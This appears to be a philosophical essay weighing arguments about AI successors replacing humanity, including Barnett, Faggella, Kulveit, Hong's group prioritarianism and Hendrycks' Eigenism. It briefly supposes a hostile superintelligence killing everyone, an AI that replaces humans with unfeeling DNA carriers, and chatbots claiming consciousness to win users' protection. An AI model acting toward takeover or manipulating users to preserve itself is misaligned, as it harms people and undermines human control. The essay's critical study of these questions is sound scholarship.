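Matthew Barnett does not propose that humanity should make way for machines. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he says that the death of every human being would be a devastating tragedy, and that he doesn't want an AI to replace him or anyone else by force. What he disputes is the idea that almost any delay to AI is worthwhile if it makes human extinction slightly less likely. He made the case in 2025, mainly to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. It runs roughly like this:

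1. Future AIs will quite probably count morally for their own sake, and it would be arbitrary to discount them for being made of silicon.
2. If they replaced us, civilisation would continue, and it might be as valuable as ours.
3. So human extinction caused by AI would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but it would not destroy all future value, as an asteroid might.
4. Delaying AI would also delay medical advances that could save people who are alive now.
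5. So a small reduction in the risk of extinction does not automatically justify a long delay.

Barnett therefore gives great weight to living people and some to future beings of any kind, but hardly any to the species as such. He compares concern for the species to the attitude of a nationalist who puts the nation's survival above the welfare of its people.

He also has a commercial interest in rapid progress because he co-founded Mechanize, a company Qureshi mentions as an example of Silicon Valley's taste for slogans about replacing all human labour. He seems to have held similar views well before he started the company, so it probably doesn't explain them, but his interest is still a reason to check his figures carefully.

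In his main calculation, he assumes that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and that a ten-year pause would halve that risk. In expectation, the pause would save 1% of the people now alive, or about 80 million. About 68 million people would die each year from other causes, or 680 million over the decade. If AI could have saved them, more than eight people would die because of the pause for each one it saved.

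Different inputs reverse the result. If a pause cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it would save more living people than would die because of the delay. Barnett took the 2% from a critic who offered it as a cautious lower bound and expected a pause to do much more good. The calculation also assumes that AI would have saved all 680 million, starting in the first year. If it would have saved only a quarter of them, a pause that cut the risk by just over two percentage points would save as many people as it lost. Still, Barnett is right that people who want a pause should count the deaths from delay, and that they can't dismiss those deaths merely by pointing to the huge number of humans who might live later. They would first have to explain why it matters that those later beings are human.

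To show how little most people care about the species, he describes two futures. In one, everyone now alive enjoys a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone now alive has two brutal years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first, and they surely would. But that preference shows only that we would not suffer terribly for the sake of the species. A more sensitive test would compare a hundred good years followed by aliens with ninety-nine good years followed by humans. Many people would probably give up the year so that humans would follow them.

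Barnett's readers raised a different objection, which does not depend on favouring humans. Even if AIs matter as much as we do, it could be worth pausing to make sure they turn out well. One reader suggested studying how to give them sociable instincts, the ability to form peaceful coalitions, and a start in life that isn't a war between rival AIs. Another said that rejecting prejudice against other species does not oblige anyone to accept every possible successor. Similarly, parents with no preference for a boy or a girl can still care whether their child is cruel.

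Barnett answers that more time does not guarantee better AIs, since people might use it to entrench their own dominance. He also expects that enforcing a pause would take extensive surveillance and coercion. He would rather offer AIs legal rights and a place in a cooperative society, with limits on anyone who threatens violence. These are serious worries about how governments would carry out a pause, but they don't show that the default pace of development is likely to produce good successors. Barnett concedes that a short period spent improving how people build AIs might bring some benefits if it had no other drawbacks.

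Effective altruists also probably overlook artificial minds less than Barnett suggests. In a survey cited in a reply to his post, about 47% of them disagreed that most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, and 22% agreed. Among those who gave AI risk top priority, however, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. Many of the people most worried about AI therefore already think that non-biological minds could matter enormously, and they may fear that the wrong AIs will take over.

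### Successors as insurance

Creating successors is much easier to defend if humanity is going to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, restate a proposal for a scenario in which the Earth becomes uninhabitable for all carbon-based life. Before that happens, people would build silicon successors with the widest possible knowledge and with human-like habits of thought and behaviour. Engineers would train these machines to act as humans do at their best, without some of our selfishness and aggression. The machines would not be uploads, because copying minds is so difficult.

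This requires much less than Shiller's argument does. The successors don't have to live better lives than humans, because the alternative is no successors at all. People who firmly reject replacement can therefore accept something like it, as Panickssery does in *why i am not a successionist*.

Lavazza and Vilaça do not require the machines to be conscious. Walter Glannon, another critic, asked whether creating such beings could produce any value if value depends on sentience. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that unconscious machines could still be useful. They would preserve a record of what humans did, and they might eventually bring conscious life back, either by making machines conscious or by repeating the natural processes that produced consciousness on Earth. The second use is more persuasive. A record that nobody will read seems to have little value, but a machine that could restart conscious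 life on an empty planet would be well worth leaving behind, just as a seed bank is worth keeping even though seeds feel nothing.

Glannon also asked whether machines that could only do right would be better than humans, who are free to go wrong. Glannon also doubted that machine learning could guarantee better successors. People would have to decide which human traits to copy, and they disagree deeply about that. Lavazza and Vilaça hope that machine learning could make the selection less controversial, but they concede that it offers no guarantee, because the machines would still start from human concepts. They also concede that interactions between the successors would be unpredictable. An algorithm seems unlikely to settle the disagreement, because somebody must first tell it which traits count as good.

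They argue that the successors might not be so different from us, citing a study in which ChatGPT-4 answered personality and behavioural tests much as randomly chosen people did. This is weak support, because a system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing would probably answer like a human whether or not it had anything resembling a human mind.

Erler objects in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, when the money and effort could go towards preventing it. They answer that they do want to prevent it first, that successors are only a fallback, and that people can work on both. This is reasonable, and Erler grants that ignoring the worst case might be irresponsible. But resources spent on successors still can't be spent on prevention. Insurance usually compensates somebody for a loss, and here no human would be left to compensate.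 People now alive would gain the comfort of knowing that something will follow them, but most would surely pay more to survive.

The policy might also fail in the case that worries many people most, a hostile superintelligent AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of friendly successors could hold such an AI back. Erler points out that if people had friendly machines that strong, they could presumably use them to stop the AI from killing everyone in the first place. If the machines were weaker than that, the hostile AI would decide whether any successors survived, and it might want their computers for itself. Erler also doubts that the hostile AI would itself make a decent successor, since people would probably have designed it purely as a powerful tool.

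Erler considers a surprising way in which artificial successors could insure us against extinction. On the psychological view of personal identity, you survive if your memories and intentions continue. If that view is right, and memories and intentions don't require experience, a machine that carried on yours could be you, even if it felt nothing. If knowledge and achievement are also good for someone who has no experiences, you could survive human extinction and do well afterwards. Erler thinks this is coherent but relies on too many disputed assumptions, and he doubts that such a life would be worth much. He would prefer to aim for conscious successors, and ideally for what he calls "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears but its members live on in another form.

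Lavazza and Vilaça have since suggested hybrids that combine digital devices with human brain organoids, which are tiny lab-grown models of the brain. These hybrids might be more likely to be conscious, and they would keep some human cells alive. But they are poorly suited to the original emergency, because the organoids would need protection on a planet where carbon-based life can no longer survive.

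### The movement for a worthy successor

Some people in the technology industry now defend succession openly. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, argues that the aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. In June 2025 he gathered AI researchers, philosophers and technologists at a $30 million mansion to discuss the idea, according to a Wired report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Tangermann's *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* quotes Faggella as saying that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion.

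A second meeting followed in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with Faggella and told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. But one researcher from a major AI company said he would accept human extinction, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

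The idea is older than these meetings. At a party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page described digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of speciesism for disagreeing. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 with the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wants to develop AI as fast as possible and has written that the movement has no particular loyalty to biology. The investor Marc Andreessen has praised e/acc thinkers, according to Vox. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted by Futurism, thinks that few people believe humans should get out of the way, but that those few hold very influential positions. Nobody seems to have counted them, and people who praise fast progress don't necessarily want humanity to end.

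Their arguments differ from Shiller's. Verdon draws on a theory in physics about how matter organises itself to capture energy, and concludes that we should help the universe move in this direction. But a tendency in nature is not a reason to assist it, just as iron's tendency to rust is not a reason to help it rust.

Faggella's argument is more appealing. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asks why we should insist on being the torch if AI could carry the flame much further and experience things we can't imagine. But one torch can light another and keep burning, so his comparison supports creating conscious machines, not giving up on humans, unless the two have to compete for resources. Shiller thinks they do, because Earth's resources are limited. However, machines that don't need air or food could live where humans can't, so the two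 might be able to share the solar system for a very long time.

*Should The Future Be Human?* sets conditions for accepting AI successors, including that they are conscious, are distinct individuals, and care about such things as art and philosophy. A powerful AI would not necessarily meet all of these conditions. For example, a machine that only wanted paperclips would study physics to make more of them, but it might have no use for music. Someone who accepts conditions like these can agree with Faggella that a worthy successor is possible and still think the AIs that companies are most likely to build would not qualify.

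### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit tries to explain why belief in succession attracts people, and he expects it to spread. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict is uncomfortable. A story in which AI is our rightful heir removes the discomfort by making the builders heroes. Kulveit also lists other sources of unease, including sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, and the wish to be on the winning side of history. Ideas that relieve these feelings tend to spread whether or not they are true.

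On this account, people build the belief from ideas that were already popular, such as contempt for humans as "apes", the campaign against speciesism, or the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children". Kulveit adds that AIs can now spread such ideas too, since chatbots that claim to be conscious may get more attention and protection from their users.

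The account is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If it is correct, belief in succession should be most common among people who build AI. The guest lists seem to fit, but Faggella chose the guests, so the lists don't show how common the belief is in the industry. Kulveit thinks builders more often calm their worries in other ways, such as by telling themselves it is better for responsible people to build advanced AI first. The account also explains only why an idea catches on, not why anyone first thought of it. Moravec was writing about mind children in 1988, long before most AI researchers had much reason to feel guilty.

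Even a well-supported explanation of this kind would not refute Shiller. A surgeon may believe in an operation partly because she has spent her career performing it, and the operation may still work. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether succession would be good, and puts his arguments against it in an appendix. One reader complained that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and that someone could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. The wish to see humanity continue can be explained in a similar way, since evolution gave us a strong attachment to our children and would have done so whether or not human survival mattered from any other point of view.

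## Counting welfare by group as a defence of human survival

Most people who reject Shiller's conclusion think something besides welfare matters, such as humanity's final value or our ties to one another. The philosopher Frank Hong thinks even someone who cares only about welfare can reject it. His *Group prioritarianism* (2024) proposes counting each group's welfare separately and giving additional welfare less weight the more a group already has. Hong accepts that there may be other reasons to keep humanity, but he wants "Team Humanity" to be open to people who find those reasons unconvincing too. This could matter in practice, since a large fraction of AI developers are utilitarians or lean that way, according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay hostile to them.

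### Utility monsters

In 1974 Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more happiness from any resource than the rest of us that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers might one day build such beings, which they call "super-beneficiaries" because "monster" could be offensive.

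"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which digital minds could turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours might fit a thousand years of experience into one. Engineers could also remove the boredom that limits human pleasures, or build minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

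Some of these ways are doubtful. The existence of fourteen stars hardly seems to make anyone's life go well, and speed helps only if welfare depends on how long a life feels. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) raised the possibility that it depends on clock time instead. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020) objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish a single being that outweighs a human from a crowd that outweighs us collectively. This is a fair objection to their definition, but a crowd is enough to create Hong's problem.

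### Replacing humans one at a time

Hong assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. He sets aside doubts about whether machines can have welfare at all. The argument for replacement then goes as follows:

1. Take a future with 100 happy humans. A future with 99 of them and ten super-beneficiaries would be better.
2. Each further swap of one human for ten super-beneficiaries is also an improvement.
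3. If one future is better than another, and that one is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
4. So the future with no humans is the best of all.

This argument only compares possible futures, so it doesn't require anyone to die early. To reject it, we have to say that at least one swap is not an improvement, which is inconsistent with most theories of welfare. If a human has 1 unit of welfare, each swap adds 999 units to the total. The average rises too, from 1 to about 10 after one swap and to 100 at the end.

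Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, would still favour the ten super-beneficiaries over the one human. Suppose they count the square root of each individual's welfare, so that a super-beneficiary with 100 units counts for 10. The ten super-beneficiaries then count for 100 in total, compared with 1 for the human. Even if no welfare above the human level counted, they would outweigh the human because there are ten of them.

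Some philosophers hold that one future can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. They can reject the first swap, because the super-beneficiaries would not otherwise have existed. But they must then deny that it is better to conserve the environment for well-off future people than to squander it and leave different, poorer people in their place. They also cannot say that a future without humans would be *worse*, which is what Hong wants to show.

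### Hong's formula

Hong's solution is to apply the prioritarian idea to groups:

overall good = *g*(welfare of the super-beneficiaries) + *g*(welfare of humans)

Here *g* is a function that rises more and more slowly, and a group's welfare is the sum of its members' welfare. Hong supports the idea with a case about polar bears. Suppose we can either set up a reserve where 100 bears will each have 5 units of welfare a year, or destroy their habitat to build a mall that gives 1,000 people 1 unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many of us would save the bears. According to Hong, this is because the bears are much the worse-off group, so their 500 units count for more.

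To apply the formula to humanity, let humans receive *x*% of all resources and super-beneficiaries *y*%. Suppose that each 1% produces 1 unit of welfare for humans or 1,000 for super-beneficiaries. We then want the largest value of *g*(1000*y*) + *g*(*x*), where *x* + *y* = 100. At the best split, moving a little more to either side gains nothing, so if *g*′ is the slope of *g*:

1000 × *g*′(1000*y*) = *g*′(*x*)

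If *g* is the square root, its slope at *w* is 1/(2√*w*), and the equation simplifies to *y* = 1000*x*. Since the two shares add up to 100%, humans get 1/1001 of the total, or about 0.1%. If *g* is the natural logarithm, its slope is 1/*w*, the equation becomes *x* = *y*, and humans get 50%. The machines' efficiency doesn't affect the split in the second case, because ln(1000*y*) equals ln *y* plus a constant.

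If super-beneficiaries were ten thousand times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare, taking the square root of each group's welfare would leave humans 0.01% of the resources. Hong points out that Shulman and Bostrom suggest the same share, but as a compromise. Their argument, which needs no new theory of value, is that utilitarians would lose almost nothing by giving humans this share, and humans might get over 90% of what they want from it, because digital minds could make the world astronomically rich.

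A thousandth of the Earth's resources would support only about eight million of today's eight billion people, although a thousandth of the universe would be plenty for us. On the island in Shiller's argument, the machine future was worth 18 times as much as the human one. The square-root rule would leave room for one nineteenth of the thousand islanders, or about 53 people, which is close to the token village that Shiller could accept anyway.

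### How steep the curve must be

Hong says that humans are safe if *g* is "concave enough", but where the curve bends matters as well as how much. The function √(*w* + 1), which is the square root curve moved one unit to the left, also rises ever more slowly, yet maximising total value with it leaves humans with nothing. If super-beneficiaries have everything, moving a small share of resources to humans adds 0.5 units of value per percentage point and loses about 1.58. The exchange gets worse as more is moved.

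In general, humans get a share only if *g* is more than 1,000 times as steep at zero as at 100,000. These are the humans' welfare if they get no resources and the super-beneficiaries' welfare if they get all the resources.

| *g*(*w*) | Steepness at 0 compared with 100,000 | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| √*w* | Infinitely greater | 0.1% |
| ln *w* | Infinitely greater | 50% |
| √(*w* + 1) | 316 times | 0% |
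| ln(*w* + 1) | 100,001 times | 49.5% |

Fairness between groups may be a reason to use a curve that bends, but it doesn't determine which one. Hong chose the square root for its simplicity. The plain logarithm protects humans best, but it falls without limit as a group's welfare approaches zero, so someone who used it would have to accept almost any loss to the machines to avoid a tiny chance that humans end up with nothing.

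### Worlds that cannot be compared

Counting by group can rank a change as an improvement even when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose a society has 1,000 units of welfare and counts as one group, with a value of √1000, or about 31.6. Its rulers then oppress bald people slightly, which turns them into a separate group with just under 500 units and leaves everyone else with 500. The total value rises to about 44.7.

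Hong calls this result ridiculous. To avoid it, he holds that worlds containing different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. On this view, creating a new group never improves the world, whether it consists of bald people or super-beneficiaries.

He can still say that replacing humanity would be bad, because humanity already exists. Humans might continue alone, share the world with super-beneficiaries, or be replaced by them. The last two futures contain the same two groups, so we can compare them, and sharing is better if *g* is steep enough. But we can't compare either with the future in which humans continue alone.

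Hong admits that his principle has the unwelcome implication that creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either. He considers a weaker principle, under which effects on groups are one consideration among several. He could then condemn the oppression for lowering total welfare, but the super-beneficiaries' enormous total might justify replacing us after all.

A further problem for Hong's theory is that humanity could lose nearly all its resources without anyone making the world worse at any step. Suppose a company plans to switch on the first ten super-beneficiaries. The theory gives no reason to stop it, because the world with them is not worse than the world without them. Once they exist, the best choice under the square-root version of the theory is to give them 99.9% of all resources.

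Others think we should object before we create beings whose claims would dominate ours. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar's argument that we have reason not to create such beings, and Conklin (2023) argues in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* that we are obliged not to create them.

### Which groups count

Hong's theory would become ordinary prioritarianism if every individual were a separate group, and the total view if everyone belonged to one group. Both views favour replacement, so his defence of humanity requires humans to be in one group and machines in another.

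Hong suggests that a group is relevant if belonging to it helps to explain large differences in welfare. Being a super-beneficiary, for example, would help to explain such differences. But someone could abuse this test by inventing a group of people who are exactly as well off as Bob. Hong answers that we can reject Bob's group because nobody deserves priority for belonging to it. He compares his theory to David Lewis's account of claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis relied on how similar possible worlds are, and we judge that similarity partly by asking which of these claims seem true.

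In an earlier draft, posted on LessWrong under the initials FSH, Hong doubted that anyone could find a good general theory of which groups count. A theory can be useful even if it is incomplete, as Lewis's was. But Hong hoped to recruit utilitarians, and if we decide which groups count by judging who deserves priority, he can't use the theory to persuade a utilitarian who doubts that humans deserve any priority.

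The result also depends on how many groups we count. Hong replies that we could not realistically make every super-beneficiary a separate group, since we would have to treat each one completely differently. But there could easily still be many groups. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If 99 equally efficient kinds of machine existed alongside humans, the logarithm would give humans 1% instead of 50%. If we instead counted 200 human nations separately against one group of machines, humans would get over 99%.

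### Ancient Egypt and the royal family

Derek Parfit objected that the average view makes the case for having children depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Hong's theory has a milder version of this problem. If an Egyptian and a non-Egyptian are equally well off today, which of them should get a chocolate bar depends on how well their groups have done throughout history. Hong welcomes this, because it could justify reparations to people whose ancestors suffered oppression. But reparations are usually for wrongs, and his formula would give the same priority to people whose ancestors suffered as much from bad weather.

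Counting the past also weakens his defence of humanity. Humans have already had a lot of welfare, so they don't start from zero, where the square root is steepest. With the square root, future humans get nothing if past human welfare exceeds 0.1% of what humans could get from all future resources. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, which is 0.02% of the 500 trillion future people Carl Sagan estimated. If all these lives are equally good, future humans would still get a small share of resources. If resources could support only 50 trillion more people, past lives would be 0.2% of that number, and future humans would get nothing.

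Hong's biggest worry about his own view involves two groups. The Few are a handful of very happy royals, and The Masses are a vast population with lives barely worth living. He says that if *g* curves sharply enough, adding one mediocre life to The Few could be better than doubling the welfare of everyone in The Masses. He might respond by measuring a group's welfare differently, with the average mattering more as the group grows, or he might accept the result. He thinks our resources could go to insects under a rule that always favoured the masses, or to super-beneficiaries under one that always favoured the happiest few.

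He concedes more than he needs to, because neither of his own functions has this result. With a logarithm, doubling a group's welfare always adds about 0.69, whatever the group's size. If the royals have 10,000 units in total, a new member with 50 units adds only 0.005. The logarithm gives a worse result when the benefit is smaller. If The Masses have a trillion units in total, it ranks giving one royal an extra unit above giving ten million poor people one each.

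### Weighting welfare by connection

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) defends humanity by giving up impartiality. He thinks we should weight each being's wellbeing by that being's connectedness to us, meaning how much it carries of the memories, values and relationships that make us who we are, and that public officials should do the same on behalf of their community. On this view, a mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a blissful supercomputer that has no ties to the city.

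This avoids Hong's sharp line between groups, since connectedness comes in degrees and machines can acquire it by living among us. To keep a group from prevailing by its size alone, Hendrycks divides the credit for each piece of a shared pattern among everyone who carries it. A hundred trillion generic AIs with lives barely worth living would then add little.

The method works much less well against super-beneficiaries. When carriers split the credit for a piece of the pattern equally, that piece contributes their *average* wellbeing. Suppose 100 people, each with a wellbeing of 1, know a song. Ignoring its size, the song contributes 1. If 1,000 machines, each with a wellbeing of 100, learn the song and the humans then die out, it contributes 100. The formula could therefore favour replacing us with very happy machines that had absorbed our culture, though private memories that only humans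 carried would be lost. Hendrycks says there may be better ways to measure connectedness.

### Whether the group itself has a claim

When Hong's best split gives both groups a share, an extra unit of welfare counts 1,000 times as much for a human as for a super-beneficiary. Curing one person's headache would be better than curing 999 equally bad headaches in machines. This difference in weight is far larger than moderate partiality could justify, and Hong doesn't present it as partiality. On his theory, it is a fact about which outcome is better, so the machines should accept it too.

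Hong's account would be easier to accept if the human group had a complaint of its own about doing badly. But he treats the group's welfare as only the sum of its members' welfare, so only the members can have complaints, and a happy person with a mild headache has no stronger complaint than a machine with a migraine. His theory is a rule for distributing welfare among individuals according to their group, and it doesn't establish that the species has an interest of its own. The group can do worse when no individual does, for example if people have fewer children, but the same is true of any total that includes people who might have existed.

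Limiting Hong's theory to welfare has an advantage. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers training an AI to rank some group of humans above any number of super-beneficiaries, and warns that the AI might conclude that human DNA is what matters and replace us with unfeeling creatures that have it. Hong's theory doesn't support this replacement, because unfeeling creatures have no welfare.

For the same reason, the theory is a poor substitute for valuing species. Hong thinks it explains why diversity seems valuable without treating diversity as a value in itself. But if the polar bears' lives contained as much suffering as pleasure, their group would have no net welfare to lose, and many people would still want to save them. The rare orchid in the flooded meadow has no welfare, so Hong's formula gives the warden no reason to choose it over the daisies.
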